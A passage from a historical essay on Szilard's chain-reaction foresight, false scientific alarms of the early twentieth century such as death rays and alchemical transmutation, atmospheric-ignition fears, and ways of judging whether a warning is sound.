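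In July Szilard calculated that a chain reaction might work in a mixture of uranium and graphite. He and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the queen of the Belgians, so they drove to Long Island to see him. He had not heard that a chain reaction was possible, but saw at once what it meant. They decided to write to President Roosevelt instead after Szilard met Alexander Sachs, an economist who offered to deliver a letter by hand. Szilard drafted the letter, and Einstein signed it.

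The letter, dated 2 August 1939, was fairly modest. It warned that a single bomb brought in by boat might destroy a whole port, but added that such bombs might be too heavy to carry by air. It asked the president to consider appointing someone to keep in touch with the physicists, help them find private money and secure a supply of uranium. Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October.

Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, on 21 October, the Army's representative explained at length that morale, not new weapons, wins wars. Wigner answered politely that in that case perhaps the Army's budget could be cut. The physicists were promised $6,000 for graphite, but the money did not arrive until the following spring. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States did an experiment on a chain reaction in natural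 uranium between the end of June 1939 and spring 1940.

Briggs stayed cautious. In June 1940 he called together a group of scientific advisers, including Fermi and Szilard, and told them at the start that he would dissolve the group when the meeting ended. He explained that if the government spent half a million dollars and nothing came of it, Congress might ask why it had listened to foreigners. In 1941 he received the MAUD report and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told Ernest Lawrence about the British results. They and others persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, and he took control of the work. Ord calculates that the United States spent over a hundred times as much on the bomb in the project's last three years as in its first three.

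The letter is usually said to have led eventually to the Manhattan Project, and Hargittai repeats this account. Wellerstein told Grace that the letter changed little. He said Sachs already knew about fission and was steering Roosevelt towards it, and that the Navy or Bush's organisation would probably have set up something similar if Briggs's committee had never existed. He considers the British report the turning point.

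The chronology supports Wellerstein. Thomson, Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant did the work that convinced Bush, and none of them needed Einstein's letter. The best argument for the letter's importance is that the committee's $6,000 paid for Fermi's graphite, an early step towards the reactor he built in 1942 and the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb. But the $6,000 would not have been hard to replace, at least once the war had made physicists useful, and Briggs's caution may have delayed the work as much as the money sped it up.

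### Did five years' foresight help?

Szilard had a five-year start on nearly everyone, but it helped him very little on the physics, because the idea of a chain reaction came easily to physicists once they knew about fission. He understood at once that fission might sustain one, but Dunning wrote the same thing in his notebook a day after seeing the fission fragments. Peierls had heard the idea of a chain reaction from Landau in 1934.

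Szilard's head start helped more with secrecy, because he had spent years thinking about what physicists should do if a chain reaction proved possible. Wellerstein considers his campaign for secrecy Szilard's most important contribution. It failed in 1939, but it got physicists used to the idea of holding papers back, and journals were doing so effectively by mid-1940. The government later took over the system.

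Katja Grace reached a similar verdict in a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. MIRI's *New report* summarises her findings. She credits Szilard with several good predictions, including a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. She finds that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project on average, but this may not have mattered, because the project fell far behind for other reasons. He and Einstein alerted Roosevelt, but the committee that followed does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

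Szilard's foresight gave him a sense of urgency that Fermi lacked. In summer 1939 Fermi went to Michigan to study cosmic rays, while Szilard sent him letters about graphite. But Szilard had neither the money nor the authority to act on that urgency. The people who persuaded governments to act in 1939 and 1941 had mostly given the matter little thought before fission, but they had new measurements and officials knew who they were.

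### Surprise and silence

Fission astonished nearly everyone, even after forty years of public argument about atomic energy. Badash and colleagues explain that the optimists had hoped to do known things more efficiently, such as hitting more nuclei. They write that nobody expected an atom to break into large pieces, because in four decades of experiments physicists had seen atoms give off only small ones. Rutherford had also taught that nuclei are so far apart that the break-up of one would not affect its neighbours. Noddack had suggested that a nucleus might break into large pieces, and Szilard and Landau had thought that one break-up could set off others, but hardly anyone had listened to them. The long debate had made the public familiar with the idea of atomic bombs but had not brought physicists any closer to discovering fission.

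Scientists were also unprepared to discuss right and wrong. Badash and colleagues found no record of anyone raising a moral objection when the American Physical Society debated the bomb in April 1939, and they found no scientist who refused to work on one that year. Auguste Piccard, the Swiss balloonist and physicist, did call fission a "diabolical discovery". The refusals they found came later, mostly from 1942 onwards. Joseph Platt, a physicist at Rochester, turned down the bomb project and worked on radar instead, partly because he thought it perverse that the first use of such an intellectual achievement should be a huge bomb.

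Their main explanation is that most physicists thought a weapon was too far off to worry about and would be a job for the next generation. Scientists were also trained to stay close to the data, and their societies did not take positions on public questions. Germany was another factor. The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow, who edited the magazine *Discovery*, wrote in 1939 that nobody could trust men with such a weapon, but that there was "no ethical problem" about making it. He argued that every large laboratory would get the same results, so America had better get them first.

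Two of these reasons conflict, since a bomb too remote to think about was also too remote to fear from Hitler. They make more sense as the views of different people. Bohr and Fermi doubted that anyone would make a bomb soon, so they had little reason to agonise over it. Szilard, Wigner and Teller thought someone might, and they did think hard about the consequences, but the one they feared was a German bomb. Szilard was making a moral demand when he asked colleagues to give up credit for their discoveries, even if he never put it that way. Hardly anyone asked in 1939 whether their own side should have the weapon, the question Soddy had put to the Independent Labour Party in Aberdeen in 1915.

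## Which other alarms and promises of the time were false?

Twenty years before Szilard took his idea for a chain reaction to the army's researchers at Woolwich, the British government asked the public for suggestions that might help win the First World War. In July 1915 the Admiralty set up a Board of Invention and Research to read them. Rutherford sat on its panel of experts, which had to sift about 100,000 proposals, according to *Ernest Rutherford*.

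### A hundred thousand inventions

The board received 10,957 proposals in its first six months, and 1,300 in a single week when German submarines were doing most damage, according to *Blackening the Moon*, a newspaper report of April 1919 that also describes some of the ideas. Several people wanted to place a giant magnet in the North Sea to collect submarines, so that the navy could go out once a week and pick them off. Another proposed to black out the moon on bright nights by pointing two dozen searchlights at it, all throwing black rays. Officials took a letter from America about enemy wireless agents seriously enough to make enquiries, and learned that the writer was an inmate of an asylum.

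A physicist could reject the magnet and the black rays without an experiment. Magnetic pull weakens so steeply with distance that a magnet strong enough to lift a submarine beside it could not move the same submarine from a mile away, and no lamp can emit darkness. The wireless letter was harder to reject because it contained no obvious mistake.

There seems to be no published count of how many proposals proved useful. When Lord Grimthorpe asked about results in March 1916, the board and its counterpart for munitions had together received 14,000 or 15,000 suggestions. According to Hansard (1916), the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Crewe replied for the government that a substantial number had turned out "distinctly useful", but he would not give a figure. He mentioned that several inventors had offered perpetual motion. The US Navy's equivalent board judged 110 of about 110,000 suggestions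 worth developing, and one went into production.

Anyone who had read those letters would expect the next inventor with a war-winning idea to be wrong, because nearly all of them were. Crewe thought the work worthwhile even if only "one in a thousand" proved practical. But he considered research by competent scientists more important, and his view is supported by Rutherford's experiments, in which he worked out how to detect submarines by sound, using water tanks in his Manchester laboratory.

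### Helium from hydrogen and tungsten

The mistakes of good chemists were harder to dismiss than the public's inventions. In February 1913 the Chemical Society in London heard that William Ramsay, Norman Collie and Hubert Patterson had passed an electric discharge through hydrogen at low pressure and found helium and neon in the tube. If the gases had not been there already, the discharge had made new elements. The acting president called it a "momentous communication". The Dominion's *25 Years Ago* (1938) reprinted a more careful newspaper report, which began "History—right or wrong".

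Air contains a little helium and neon, so the gases might have leaked in from outside or escaped from the glass and the metal electrodes, where they had been trapped. Even a minute leak could mislead a careful chemist, because charcoal cooled in liquid air soaks up nitrogen, oxygen and argon but leaves most of the helium and neon. Collie thought a leak most improbable, and The Alchemy Website, an enthusiast's collection, quotes him as saying that J. J. Thomson had found the gases too. But Thomson believed that they had been trapped in the metal all along.

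Robert Strutt and Thomas Merton repeated the experiment and could not reproduce the result, but no single test ended the argument. In August 1914 the chemist Herbert Baker reviewed a later paper by Collie's group for the Royal Society. He recommended publishing it although nobody could explain the results, and expected that "something is bound to emerge sooner or later" (*Referee's report by Herbert Brereton Baker*). The war interrupted the work, and chemists gradually came to assume that the helium had been there from the start.

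In March 1922 newspapers across the United States announced that two Chicago chemists had turned tungsten into helium. In *Experimental Attempts to Decompose Tungsten at High Temperatures*, Wendt and Irion (1922) described baking a glass bulb for fifteen hours while pumping out the air, then discharging a condenser at about 30,000 volts through a very fine tungsten wire. The wire vanished in a flash, at a temperature they put above 20,000 degrees, and the gas left in the bulb showed the bright yellow spectral line of helium. They also exploded wires in carbon dioxide, which they then absorbed chemically. On average, about one cubic centimetre of other gas remained, compared with the four that a wire turned entirely into helium would have produced.

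Wendt and Irion were more cautious than the newspapers. They had an accident and lost the sample they meant to analyse, and Wendt then fell ill. They wrote that "nothing is proved beyond the importance of the problem" and the promise of the method, and regretted the exaggerated press account. Theodore Richards, a Harvard chemist and Nobel laureate, had also wanted to see the details, but he said in The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic Theory Intact Despite New Discovery* that Wendt was a careful experimenter, so the presumption was in his favour.

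In *Disintegration of Elements*, Rutherford suggested that the helium had been trapped in the material. He added that breaking up heavy atoms should release a great deal of energy, so the extra heat would be a much better test than the colour of the light.

Wendt and Irion's own figures support Rutherford's objection to their claim that exploding tungsten wires produced helium. If the cubic centimetre of gas had been helium, and each atom had come out with the energy of an alpha particle from radium, the explosion would have equalled five or six kilograms of TNT. It did not even break a well-made glass bulb. Rutherford was wrong to assume that tungsten would release energy in turning into helium, but the correct assumption counts just as strongly against the claim. Modern atomic masses imply that making that much helium from tungsten would absorb about 15 million joules, far more than the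 45 joules held in the condenser. In 1924 Samuel Allison and William Harkins, also in Chicago, exploded wires in a vacuum and found no helium.

Fritz Paneth and Kurt Peters in Berlin reported in *On the transmutation of hydrogen into helium* (1926) that hydrogen absorbed in palladium had produced traces of helium. Of the false claims, theirs was closest to the reaction that Aston had described in his 1922 speech. They withdrew it the following year, after finding that glass gives off helium when heated in hydrogen.

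### Gold from mercury

Adolf Miethe, a photographic chemist in Berlin, and his colleague Hans Stammreich announced in 1924 that they had found gold in the black deposits inside a mercury lamp. Mercury usually contains traces of gold, but they had distilled theirs first to remove them. The Spectator (1924) quoted a newspaper correspondent who thought Miethe's reputation was enough to dispel all doubts. The claim also appealed to a country that owed war reparations, and The Harvard Crimson used that angle in its headline, *Germans May Yet Solve Indemnity Difficulties* (1924).

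The following year Hantaro Nagaoka, a respected physicist in Tokyo, reported finding gold after a 600,000-volt discharge between tungsten and mercury. Soddy proposed that a mercury nucleus could absorb an electron, which would lower its charge by one and turn mercury, element 80, into gold, element 79. But absorbing an electron would hardly change the mass of the nucleus, and Aston pointed out that no known isotope of mercury had about the same mass as gold.

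Chemistry World recounts how Fritz Haber, who had won a Nobel Prize for making ammonia from the nitrogen in air, repeated both experiments. He first announced that he had confirmed them, but then found that the gold was contamination, in one case from an assistant's spectacles. According to The Alchemy Website, H. H. Sheldon and Roger Estey of New York University ran a gold-free mercury lamp three times, for 30 to 50 hours each, and found no gold. Sheldon was the physicist who in 1933 declined to agree with Rutherford that atomic power was hopeless.

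Ramsay, Soddy and Haber all won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, yet each made or supported a false claim of transmutation. A chemist's reputation was therefore a poor guide to whether a claim was true, but repeating the experiment worked well. In November 1924, long before Haber's retraction, a chemist quoted in The Harvard Crimson judged three of the claims correctly. He accepted Rutherford's transmutation of nitrogen because several other laboratories had repeated it, considered the tungsten result unconfirmed, and noted that other reputable chemists had failed to get Miethe's gold. Nobody could check Soddy's 1915 warning this way, because he did not claim that anyone had released atomic energy yet.

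### Radium by the kilogram

In 1904 a researcher in Paris said that a kilogram of radium could kill the city's population. *Fifty Years Before the Atom Bomb* quotes him as expecting people to die "just as easily as mice". He was right about the injuries radium could cause, but the gamma rays from a kilogram would kill only people who stayed close to it. A person one metre away would receive a fatal dose in about half an hour. At ten metres that would take more than two days, and at a hundred metres more than seven months.

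Radium inside the body is far more dangerous. A few millionths of a gram in the bones killed some of the American women who painted watch dials with it in the 1910s and 1920s, so a kilogram spread through the city's food could have killed very large numbers of people. But nobody had a kilogram, and the gram that American women bought for Marie Curie in 1921 cost about $100,000.

People who promised cheap power from radium also ignored how scarce it was. A gram of radium gives off roughly an eighth of a watt of heat, so even a perfect engine would need more than six kilograms for each horsepower. At the 1921 price, that much radium would have cost over $600 million. In 1903 the chemist William Crookes told the public that the energy in one gram could lift the British fleet several thousand feet into the air. That energy could actually lift only one small warship that high, and the lift would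 take thousands of years.

Anyone who knew radium's heat output and price could see that it would never drive a motor car. Soddy knew both, and hoped instead to speed up the decay of uranium, which was cheap enough that price alone could not rule out the idea.

### The death ray

In May 1924 several newspapers urged the government to buy a "death ray" from an English inventor, Harry Grindell Matthews. According to *The death ray men*, people claimed that it could kill at long range, explode gunpowder and stop engines, which would have made it a defence against bombers. On 22 May a member of parliament asked the government to test the ray before a foreign power bought it (Hansard, 1924). Grindell Matthews was not obviously a fraud, as another member claimed that the Admiralty had once paid him £25,000 for a way to steer vessels by wireless.

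In his demonstration for officials, he lit an electric lamp and stopped a small motorcycle engine, both from about fifteen yards away. The Air Ministry asked for another test under its own conditions and offered £1,000 if it succeeded. He refused and left the country. *The "Death Ray"*, a newspaper report, gives his account that the ministry had promised to decide after one demonstration, then asked for three, and then wanted more.

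William Leach, the junior air minister, told the House of Commons on 28 May that his department could reproduce everything Grindell Matthews had shown. But he said officials had not been allowed to test the ray properly, so whether there was anything in it was "a matter which remains unexplored" (Hansard, 1924).

The ministry treated the claim sensibly. It risked a thousand pounds and asked only for a demonstration that the inventor could not control. His complaint about changing terms may have been fair, but someone with a working ray had little to lose from another test. Szilard's idea could not be tested this way ten years later, because he had nothing to demonstrate.

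Other inventors kept claiming to have such rays. In October 1934 H. E. Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of research, asked the physiologist A. V. Hill whether a death ray was possible. According to Physiology News, Hill suggested asking the radio experts at the National Physical Laboratory how much power it would take to boil a kilogram of water.

Heating a kilogram of water from room temperature to boiling takes about 335,000 joules. To do this in a minute, a radio beam must deliver 5,600 watts to a target of about a hundredth of a square metre. A transmitter that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over 12.6 million square metres at a distance of one kilometre, so by this rough calculation it would need about seven million megawatts. An aerial that concentrated the beam a thousandfold would reduce this to seven thousand megawatts, still more than ten thousand times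 the power of the strongest broadcasting station of the day.

The calculation ruled out every death ray that worked by radio heating. The same experts pointed out that an aircraft should reflect enough radio energy to reveal its position, which led to the Daventry radar experiment.

### Setting fire to the air

No calculation that short could refute the fear that one atomic explosion would ignite the whole planet. Rutherford joked about it in 1903 and Aston mentioned it in 1922, and both relied on the same measurements that made an atomic bomb conceivable. Millikan's point about stable elements did not cover air and water, whose light nuclei can release energy by joining.

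To settle the question, physicists needed to know how often nuclei in a very hot gas would react. In 1938 Gamow and Edward Teller used Gamow's theory of the barrier around the nucleus to calculate reaction rates inside stars. Before then, nobody could have shown by calculation that Aston's fear was groundless.

Teller raised the question again in the summer of 1942, when a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. He asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and set off their neighbours. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, the leading authority on fusion, did the calculation and found such a reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. According to Nautilus, Bethe found unjustified assumptions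 in Teller's calculation.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report of August 1946, a year after the first test of a bomb, in New Mexico. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain its logic. A fire in the air can spread only if the reactions produce energy faster than the hot air loses it, so the three physicists compared the two rates:

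safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compares the energy that fusing nitrogen in the air would produce with the energy it would lose. If the loss is greater, the reaction dies out. The paper deliberately overestimates production by assuming that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, and that every reaction releases 17.7 million electron volts, the most thought to be available. Hot nuclei lose energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes.

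At lower temperatures the losses are thousands of times greater than the gains. This factor falls as the air gets hotter, and *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 essay that works through the report, gives its lowest value as 1.6. That margin is uncomfortably small when the planet is at stake, but the air reaches that point only at more than 100 billion degrees. The alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres, so the bomb would also have to heat a ball of air with at least that radius, or most of them would carry their energy out of it.

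| | To reach the smallest margin | First atomic test, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | more than 100 billion degrees | a few million degrees |
| Energy | more than 20,000 megatons, all of it in the air | about 0.02 megatons |

At most about one per cent of a bomb's energy would heat the air in the required way, so the first bomb fell short by a factor of around a hundred million. A larger ball of air would not help, because the X-rays would collide with electrons as they escaped and carry off even more energy.

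Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nevertheless recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured it in the 1950s with an accelerator built for the purpose, and Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed. One of the experimenters, Alexander Zucker, later said that nobody had told him and his colleagues directly why the measurements were wanted.

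In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating the chance of disaster as slightly less than one in three million. Other retellings put it at three in a million. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The surviving calculation supports Bethe, since it compares rates of energy and does not give a probability.

Ord is less satisfied with how the scientists handled the risk. They checked their own work in secret, without outside reviewers, and they wanted the bomb to succeed. He also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954. American physicists expected that hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because a form of lithium they had treated as inert reacted. Ord argues that if they could overlook that reaction, they could also have overlooked one in the air.

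Ord is right that someone outside the project should have checked, but the lithium error is a weaker parallel than it looks. At Castle Bravo, physicists tried to predict the yield and were wrong by a factor of three. In the calculation about the air, they were looking for an upper limit. They exaggerated the danger at each doubtful step and still found that the bomb fell short of igniting the air by a factor of a hundred million. An overlooked reaction would have had to be enormously easier to start than the one they considered. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and water with about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the oceans contain.

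## Could anyone in 1935 have told the sound warnings from the false ones?

By the end of 1935, a well-read official in London could have read that atomic explosives would one day destroy cities, that an experiment might destroy the planet, and that atoms would never do either. He could also have read that an inventor had a ray that could stop engines at a distance, and that a Berlin professor had made gold from mercury. Reputable scientists had made most of these claims. If he worked at the War Office, he might also have seen Szilard's patent application.

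### Eight claims and what happened

| Claim | Energy | Means of release | Weapon | Date | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells, 1914 | Right, from Soddy | Invented element | Right about air attack on cities, wrong about slow burning | Discovery close by luck, war 11 years late | Wrong about world government |
| Soddy, 1915 | Coal figure right within a factor of two | Wrong: faster decay | Right, but far too weak | From the next day to centuries | Right that war would continue |
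| Death ray, 1924 | No figure | Secret ray | False | Already built | None |
| Gold from mercury, 1924 | No claim | False | No claim | Already done | None |
| Millikan, 1928 | Right for breaking up common elements | Wrong: none to be had | Wrong: no great damage possible | Never | Wrong: nothing to fear |
| Rutherford, 1933 | Right | Right about proton beams | Not mentioned | None in the fullest reports | Not mentioned |
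| Szilard, 1934 | Right in principle | Right pattern, wrong elements | Right | None | Right about disaster |
| Igniting the planet, 1903–35 | Right for hydrogen, wrong for most elements | Unknown detonator | An accident | None | False |

None of the forecasters did well on every point, and the dates they predicted were worthless. Most were right about the amount of energy, which they took from published measurements. Only Szilard and Rutherford said anything useful about how to release it, and Rutherford's was the narrower point that proton beams would not work.

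The scores also depend on how strict the judge is. Gizmodo faults Wells for thinking that his bomb would explode with no more force than ordinary high explosive. A more generous reader would credit him with predicting that atomic bombs would fall on capitals. Historians who say that Soddy foresaw the bomb are being similarly generous, since he was wrong about the process.

By that standard the false claims deserve some credit too. Armies can now burn through small drones with laser beams, and in 1941 physicists at Harvard turned mercury into radioactive gold by bombarding it with fast neutrons. Someone who predicted in 1924 that a destructive ray or artificial gold would come one day, by some means, would have been as right as Soddy. Harry Grindell Matthews and Adolf Miethe were wrong because they claimed to have done it already.

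Millikan's case is the hardest for anyone who hopes to judge by the quality of the evidence. He argued correctly from Aston's atomic masses that breaking up the common elements would release no energy. But in *Available Energy*, an address to industrial chemists in New York, Millikan (1928) went on to dismiss every kind of atomic disintegration as a source of energy, arguing that the radioactive elements were "necessarily negligible in quantity".

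Millikan discussed the joining of light nuclei at length in this address, although Badash and colleagues say that he ignored fusion. He believed that cosmic rays, penetrating radiation from space, were the "birth-cries" of helium, oxygen and silicon atoms forming from hydrogen. If so, the absorption coefficients of the three kinds of ray should in theory have been 0.30, 0.08 and 0.04 per metre of water. He and a colleague had measured 0.35, 0.08 and 0.04, which left "no doubt whatever" in their minds. Because the rays were as strong at midnight as at noon, he decided that atoms were not forming in the sun or any other star, and that high temperature and density probably hindered the process.

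He had it backwards, because heat and density make fusion possible in stars. The rays are mostly fast charged particles. By 1933 Arthur Compton's surveys had shown that the rays are weaker near the equator, where the earth's magnetic field turns charged particles away. So a reader in 1935 could have known that a Nobel laureate had matched three predictions to three measurements and still misunderstood what he was measuring.

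### Testing the marks

A careful reader might have looked for six marks of a sound claim.

| Claim | Measured quantity behind it | Missing step named | Others who agreed | Standing in science | Response to evidence | What critics had shown by 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | Radium's heat, from Soddy | No | A few scientists | None | Moved his dates | Nobody could alter decay |
| Soddy | Radium's heat | Only in general terms | A few scientists | High | Stayed just as sure | Nobody could alter decay |
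| Death ray | None | No | Some newspapers and politicians | None | Refused a second test | Radio beams were far too weak |
| Gold from mercury | Traces of gold | No | Nagaoka and, briefly, Haber | High | Haber withdrew | Gold came from contamination |
| Millikan | Atomic masses | No | Many physicists | High | Changed his mind by 1928 | Wrong about cosmic rays |
| Rutherford | Share of protons that hit | No | Many physicists | Highest | Less dismissive after 1933 | Nothing |
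| Szilard | Atomic masses, one of them wrong | Yes | Almost nobody | Low in this field | Dropped ideas that failed | Charged particles could not carry a chain |
| Igniting the planet | Atomic masses | No | A few scientists | High | Nobody tested it | Most elements could not explode |

Checking whether a warning rested on a measured quantity would have ruled out only the death ray. The other warnings were based on real numbers, and the trouble lay in how people reasoned from those numbers to their conclusions.

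A better test is whether a warning named the specific step that was still missing. Soddy thought that people would control atomic energy once they could transmute elements at will, but the transmutations of 1919 and 1932 produced no useful energy. Szilard was looking for an element that would multiply neutrons, and finding one would have been enough to produce it.

Szilard's idea could also be proved false, because there were only 92 elements to try, and it did fail for beryllium and indium. No experiment could disprove Soddy's prophecy that somebody would find a way, since it might still come true later. But the fact that a claim can be tested is little evidence that it is true.

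Agreement among scientists is misleading about as often as it is helpful. Laboratories in Berlin and Tokyo, using different apparatus, both mistakenly reported making gold from mercury, and Haber at first confirmed the result. Soddy, Parsons, Eddington and Vernadsky all feared an atomic weapon, but none had evidence the others lacked about how the energy could be released. The sceptics were more numerous and relied largely on the same facts about bombardment and decay. Agreement is much stronger evidence when people have made separate observations that could have disagreed than when they have all relied on the same writer, such as Aston.

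A person's scientific standing was no better a guide to whether their warning was sound than it had been for the transmutation claims. Nobel laureates supported claims on every side, while Szilard, who had no authority in nuclear physics, came closest to getting the physics right.

Readiness to revise a claim is a sign of honesty, but honest people can still be wrong. Grindell Matthews's refusal to repeat his demonstration was a good reason to distrust him. Paneth and Peters were honest enough to withdraw their helium claim, but it had still been false. Millikan admitted in *Available Energy* that "many of us" had once thought all matter held releasable energy. He had changed his mind in response to better measurements, but his new opinion proved too sweeping. Soddy, who hardly changed his mind, was nearer the truth about weapons.

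The most useful test is how much of each claim the critics had refuted. Rutherford's objection to helium from tungsten and the radio experts' objection to death rays covered every version of those claims then being made. Rutherford's argument against proton beams was just as good, but it did not cover reactions carried by neutrons. Millikan had refuted the exploding planet for iron and silicon but not for hydrogen, so this test does not distinguish the fear for the oceans from Soddy's fear of a bomb. Only Soddy's fear was sound, but nobody in 1935 had a calculation that could show that.

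Other signs of a sound warning are visible only in hindsight. Szilard's mention of uranium and Soddy's persistence look prescient only because uranium turned out to work. The date 1933 in Wells's novel would have been forgotten if Szilard had thought of the chain reaction a year later.

So a competent physicist in 1935 could have dismissed the death ray and the gold, and could have seen that the sceptics had not ruled out every means of releasing atomic energy. He could also have picked out Szilard's idea as the one worth testing, though he could not have known that it would succeed.

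### What research on warnings adds

The sociologist Allan Mazur re-examined 31 controversies about the dangers of technology from 1948 to 1971, collected earlier by the American researcher Edward Lawless, to see which alarms had been justified. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, he judged 18 true and 13 false. Alarms were more often true when they began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. They were also more often true when they appeared alone than when the news was already full of similar scares. The amount of publicity was unrelated to whether an alarm was true.

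Mazur's best mark of a sound warning, that it comes from a research institution, would have misled the official of 1935. Miethe reported his gold from an established laboratory, while Soddy gave his warning to a branch of a political party and Szilard put his in a patent. Isolation works a little better as a mark, since the claims about tungsten, mercury and palladium came within four years of one another, and the death ray claim came at a time of intense worry about bombers. But Mazur had only 31 cases, and Resources notes that one of the most important warnings among them, about the pesticide DDT, reached the public through Rachel Carson, a writer who did not work in a research institution.

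In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy studied experts who had foreseen a disaster but failed to persuade anyone. They call these experts Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth. One was an accountant who saw that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud, and another was a scientist who warned that the New Orleans levees would not withstand a powerful hurricane. Clarke explains in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that they used these cases to build a "Cassandra Coefficient" with four parts: the person giving the warning, the issue, the people who have to decide, and the critics.

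Several of their observations fit the 1930s. According to MIT News, Clarke told an MIT audience that people discount a danger because it has never happened before, and that decision-makers ask which other experts agree. Szilard met both responses. Clarke also said that genuine Cassandras show their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. That is a good habit, but surviving the challenge proves little when the claim is only that some unknown process exists. No physicist in 1934 could have proved Szilard wrong without testing every element.

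The larger problem is that Clarke and Eddy derived their criteria mainly from warnings that came true. To find out whether a trait separates sound warnings from false ones, they would have had to look for it equally hard in both. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a professional investor, applied 24 of the criteria to the warning about Madoff, one of the book's own examples of a warning that came true. Ten supported the warning, eight clearly did not, and six were unclear or probably did not, so the reviewer would have given it fairly low priority. He rated all the other warnings he tried a firm "maybe".

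The coefficient is no more useful for judging Soddy's claims, because a list of personal traits cannot distinguish a sound claim from a false one by the same man. Soddy was a proven expert who relied on data, felt personally responsible and had an off-putting manner, all of which count in a Cassandra's favour. But he had the same qualities when he suggested that a lost race had mastered atomic energy in prehistoric times.

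A third group of researchers set out to count false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner wrote *The precautionary principle and false alarms* for the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. The first volume had described how governments ignored good early warnings about hazards such as asbestos. Critics replied that governments also overreact, so Hansen and Tickner searched books, journals and websites for examples and interviewed experts. They found 88 alleged false alarms about health or the environment, most of them in a few works critical of regulation, and compared each with later scientific reviews.

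| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm on which no regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Action against one risk created another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a feared return of swine flu in the United States in 1976, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, resistance to irradiated food, and a maize disease that did much less damage in 1971 than officials had expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking precautions.

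Hansen and Tickner's count does not support the idea that most warnings are true. They counted a warning as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on it and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the danger was not real. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false and did harm, but it is among the 11 because no government restricted the vaccine. The death ray and the burning planet would be there too. Only a third of the cases turned out to be real risks, and another third remain unsettled. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They do show that people who complain of regulatory overreaction often choose poor examples.

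All this research is also limited by a difference between health hazards and inventions that don't exist yet. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, when people were already breathing the dust, so doctors could look for the injured. In 1935 nobody had produced a nuclear chain reaction, so there were no injured people to examine.

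### Belief, a precaution or an experiment

In July 1920 a reviewer in The Spectator (1920) quoted Soddy's remark that the discovery might come almost at once, and hoped that by then the world would have heeded his plea for peaceful use. The reviewer believed the warning, or at least took it seriously, but there was nothing further to do about it. Szilard's idea was less believable than Soddy's in its details, but people could act on it.

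A small calculation shows how an idea can deserve a test without deserving belief. Every number in it is invented except the £2,000 that Szilard wanted for his search. Suppose that one in 200 ideas like his is right, which is odds of 1 to 199. Suppose that 60 per cent of the right ideas name a step that someone can test, against 15 per cent of the wrong ones. Suppose also that critics have refuted only the present method for 90 per cent of the right ideas and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each mark multiplies the odds by the ratio between those percentages:

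(1/199) × (60/15) × (90/30) = 12/199

An idea with both marks therefore has about a 5.7 per cent chance of being sound, which is eleven times the chance before considering the marks, but still low. The multiplication assumes that the marks are independent. They probably overlap, so the true gain would be smaller.

Lindemann's argument for sealing the patent gives a threshold for any action, its cost divided by its benefit if the idea is right:

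| Action | Cost | Benefit if the idea is right | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal the patent | £20 | £10,000 | 0.2 per cent |
| Test the elements | £2,000 | £800,000 | 0.25 per cent |
| Build a bomb industry | £50 million | £100 million | 50 per cent |

The £800,000 is the assumed value of finding the reaction early, £1 million, multiplied by an assumed 80 per cent chance that a search would find it if it exists. With a 5.7 per cent chance that it exists, the search has an expected benefit of about £45,000. At those odds, the patent and the search are both good value, and the bomb industry would be a reckless waste.

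A search would also provide far more information than any mark. If a search had a 1 per cent chance of giving a positive result when no such element exists, a positive result would raise the probability that one exists from 5.7 to 83 per cent, enough to justify the industry. A negative result would lower it to 1.2 per cent.

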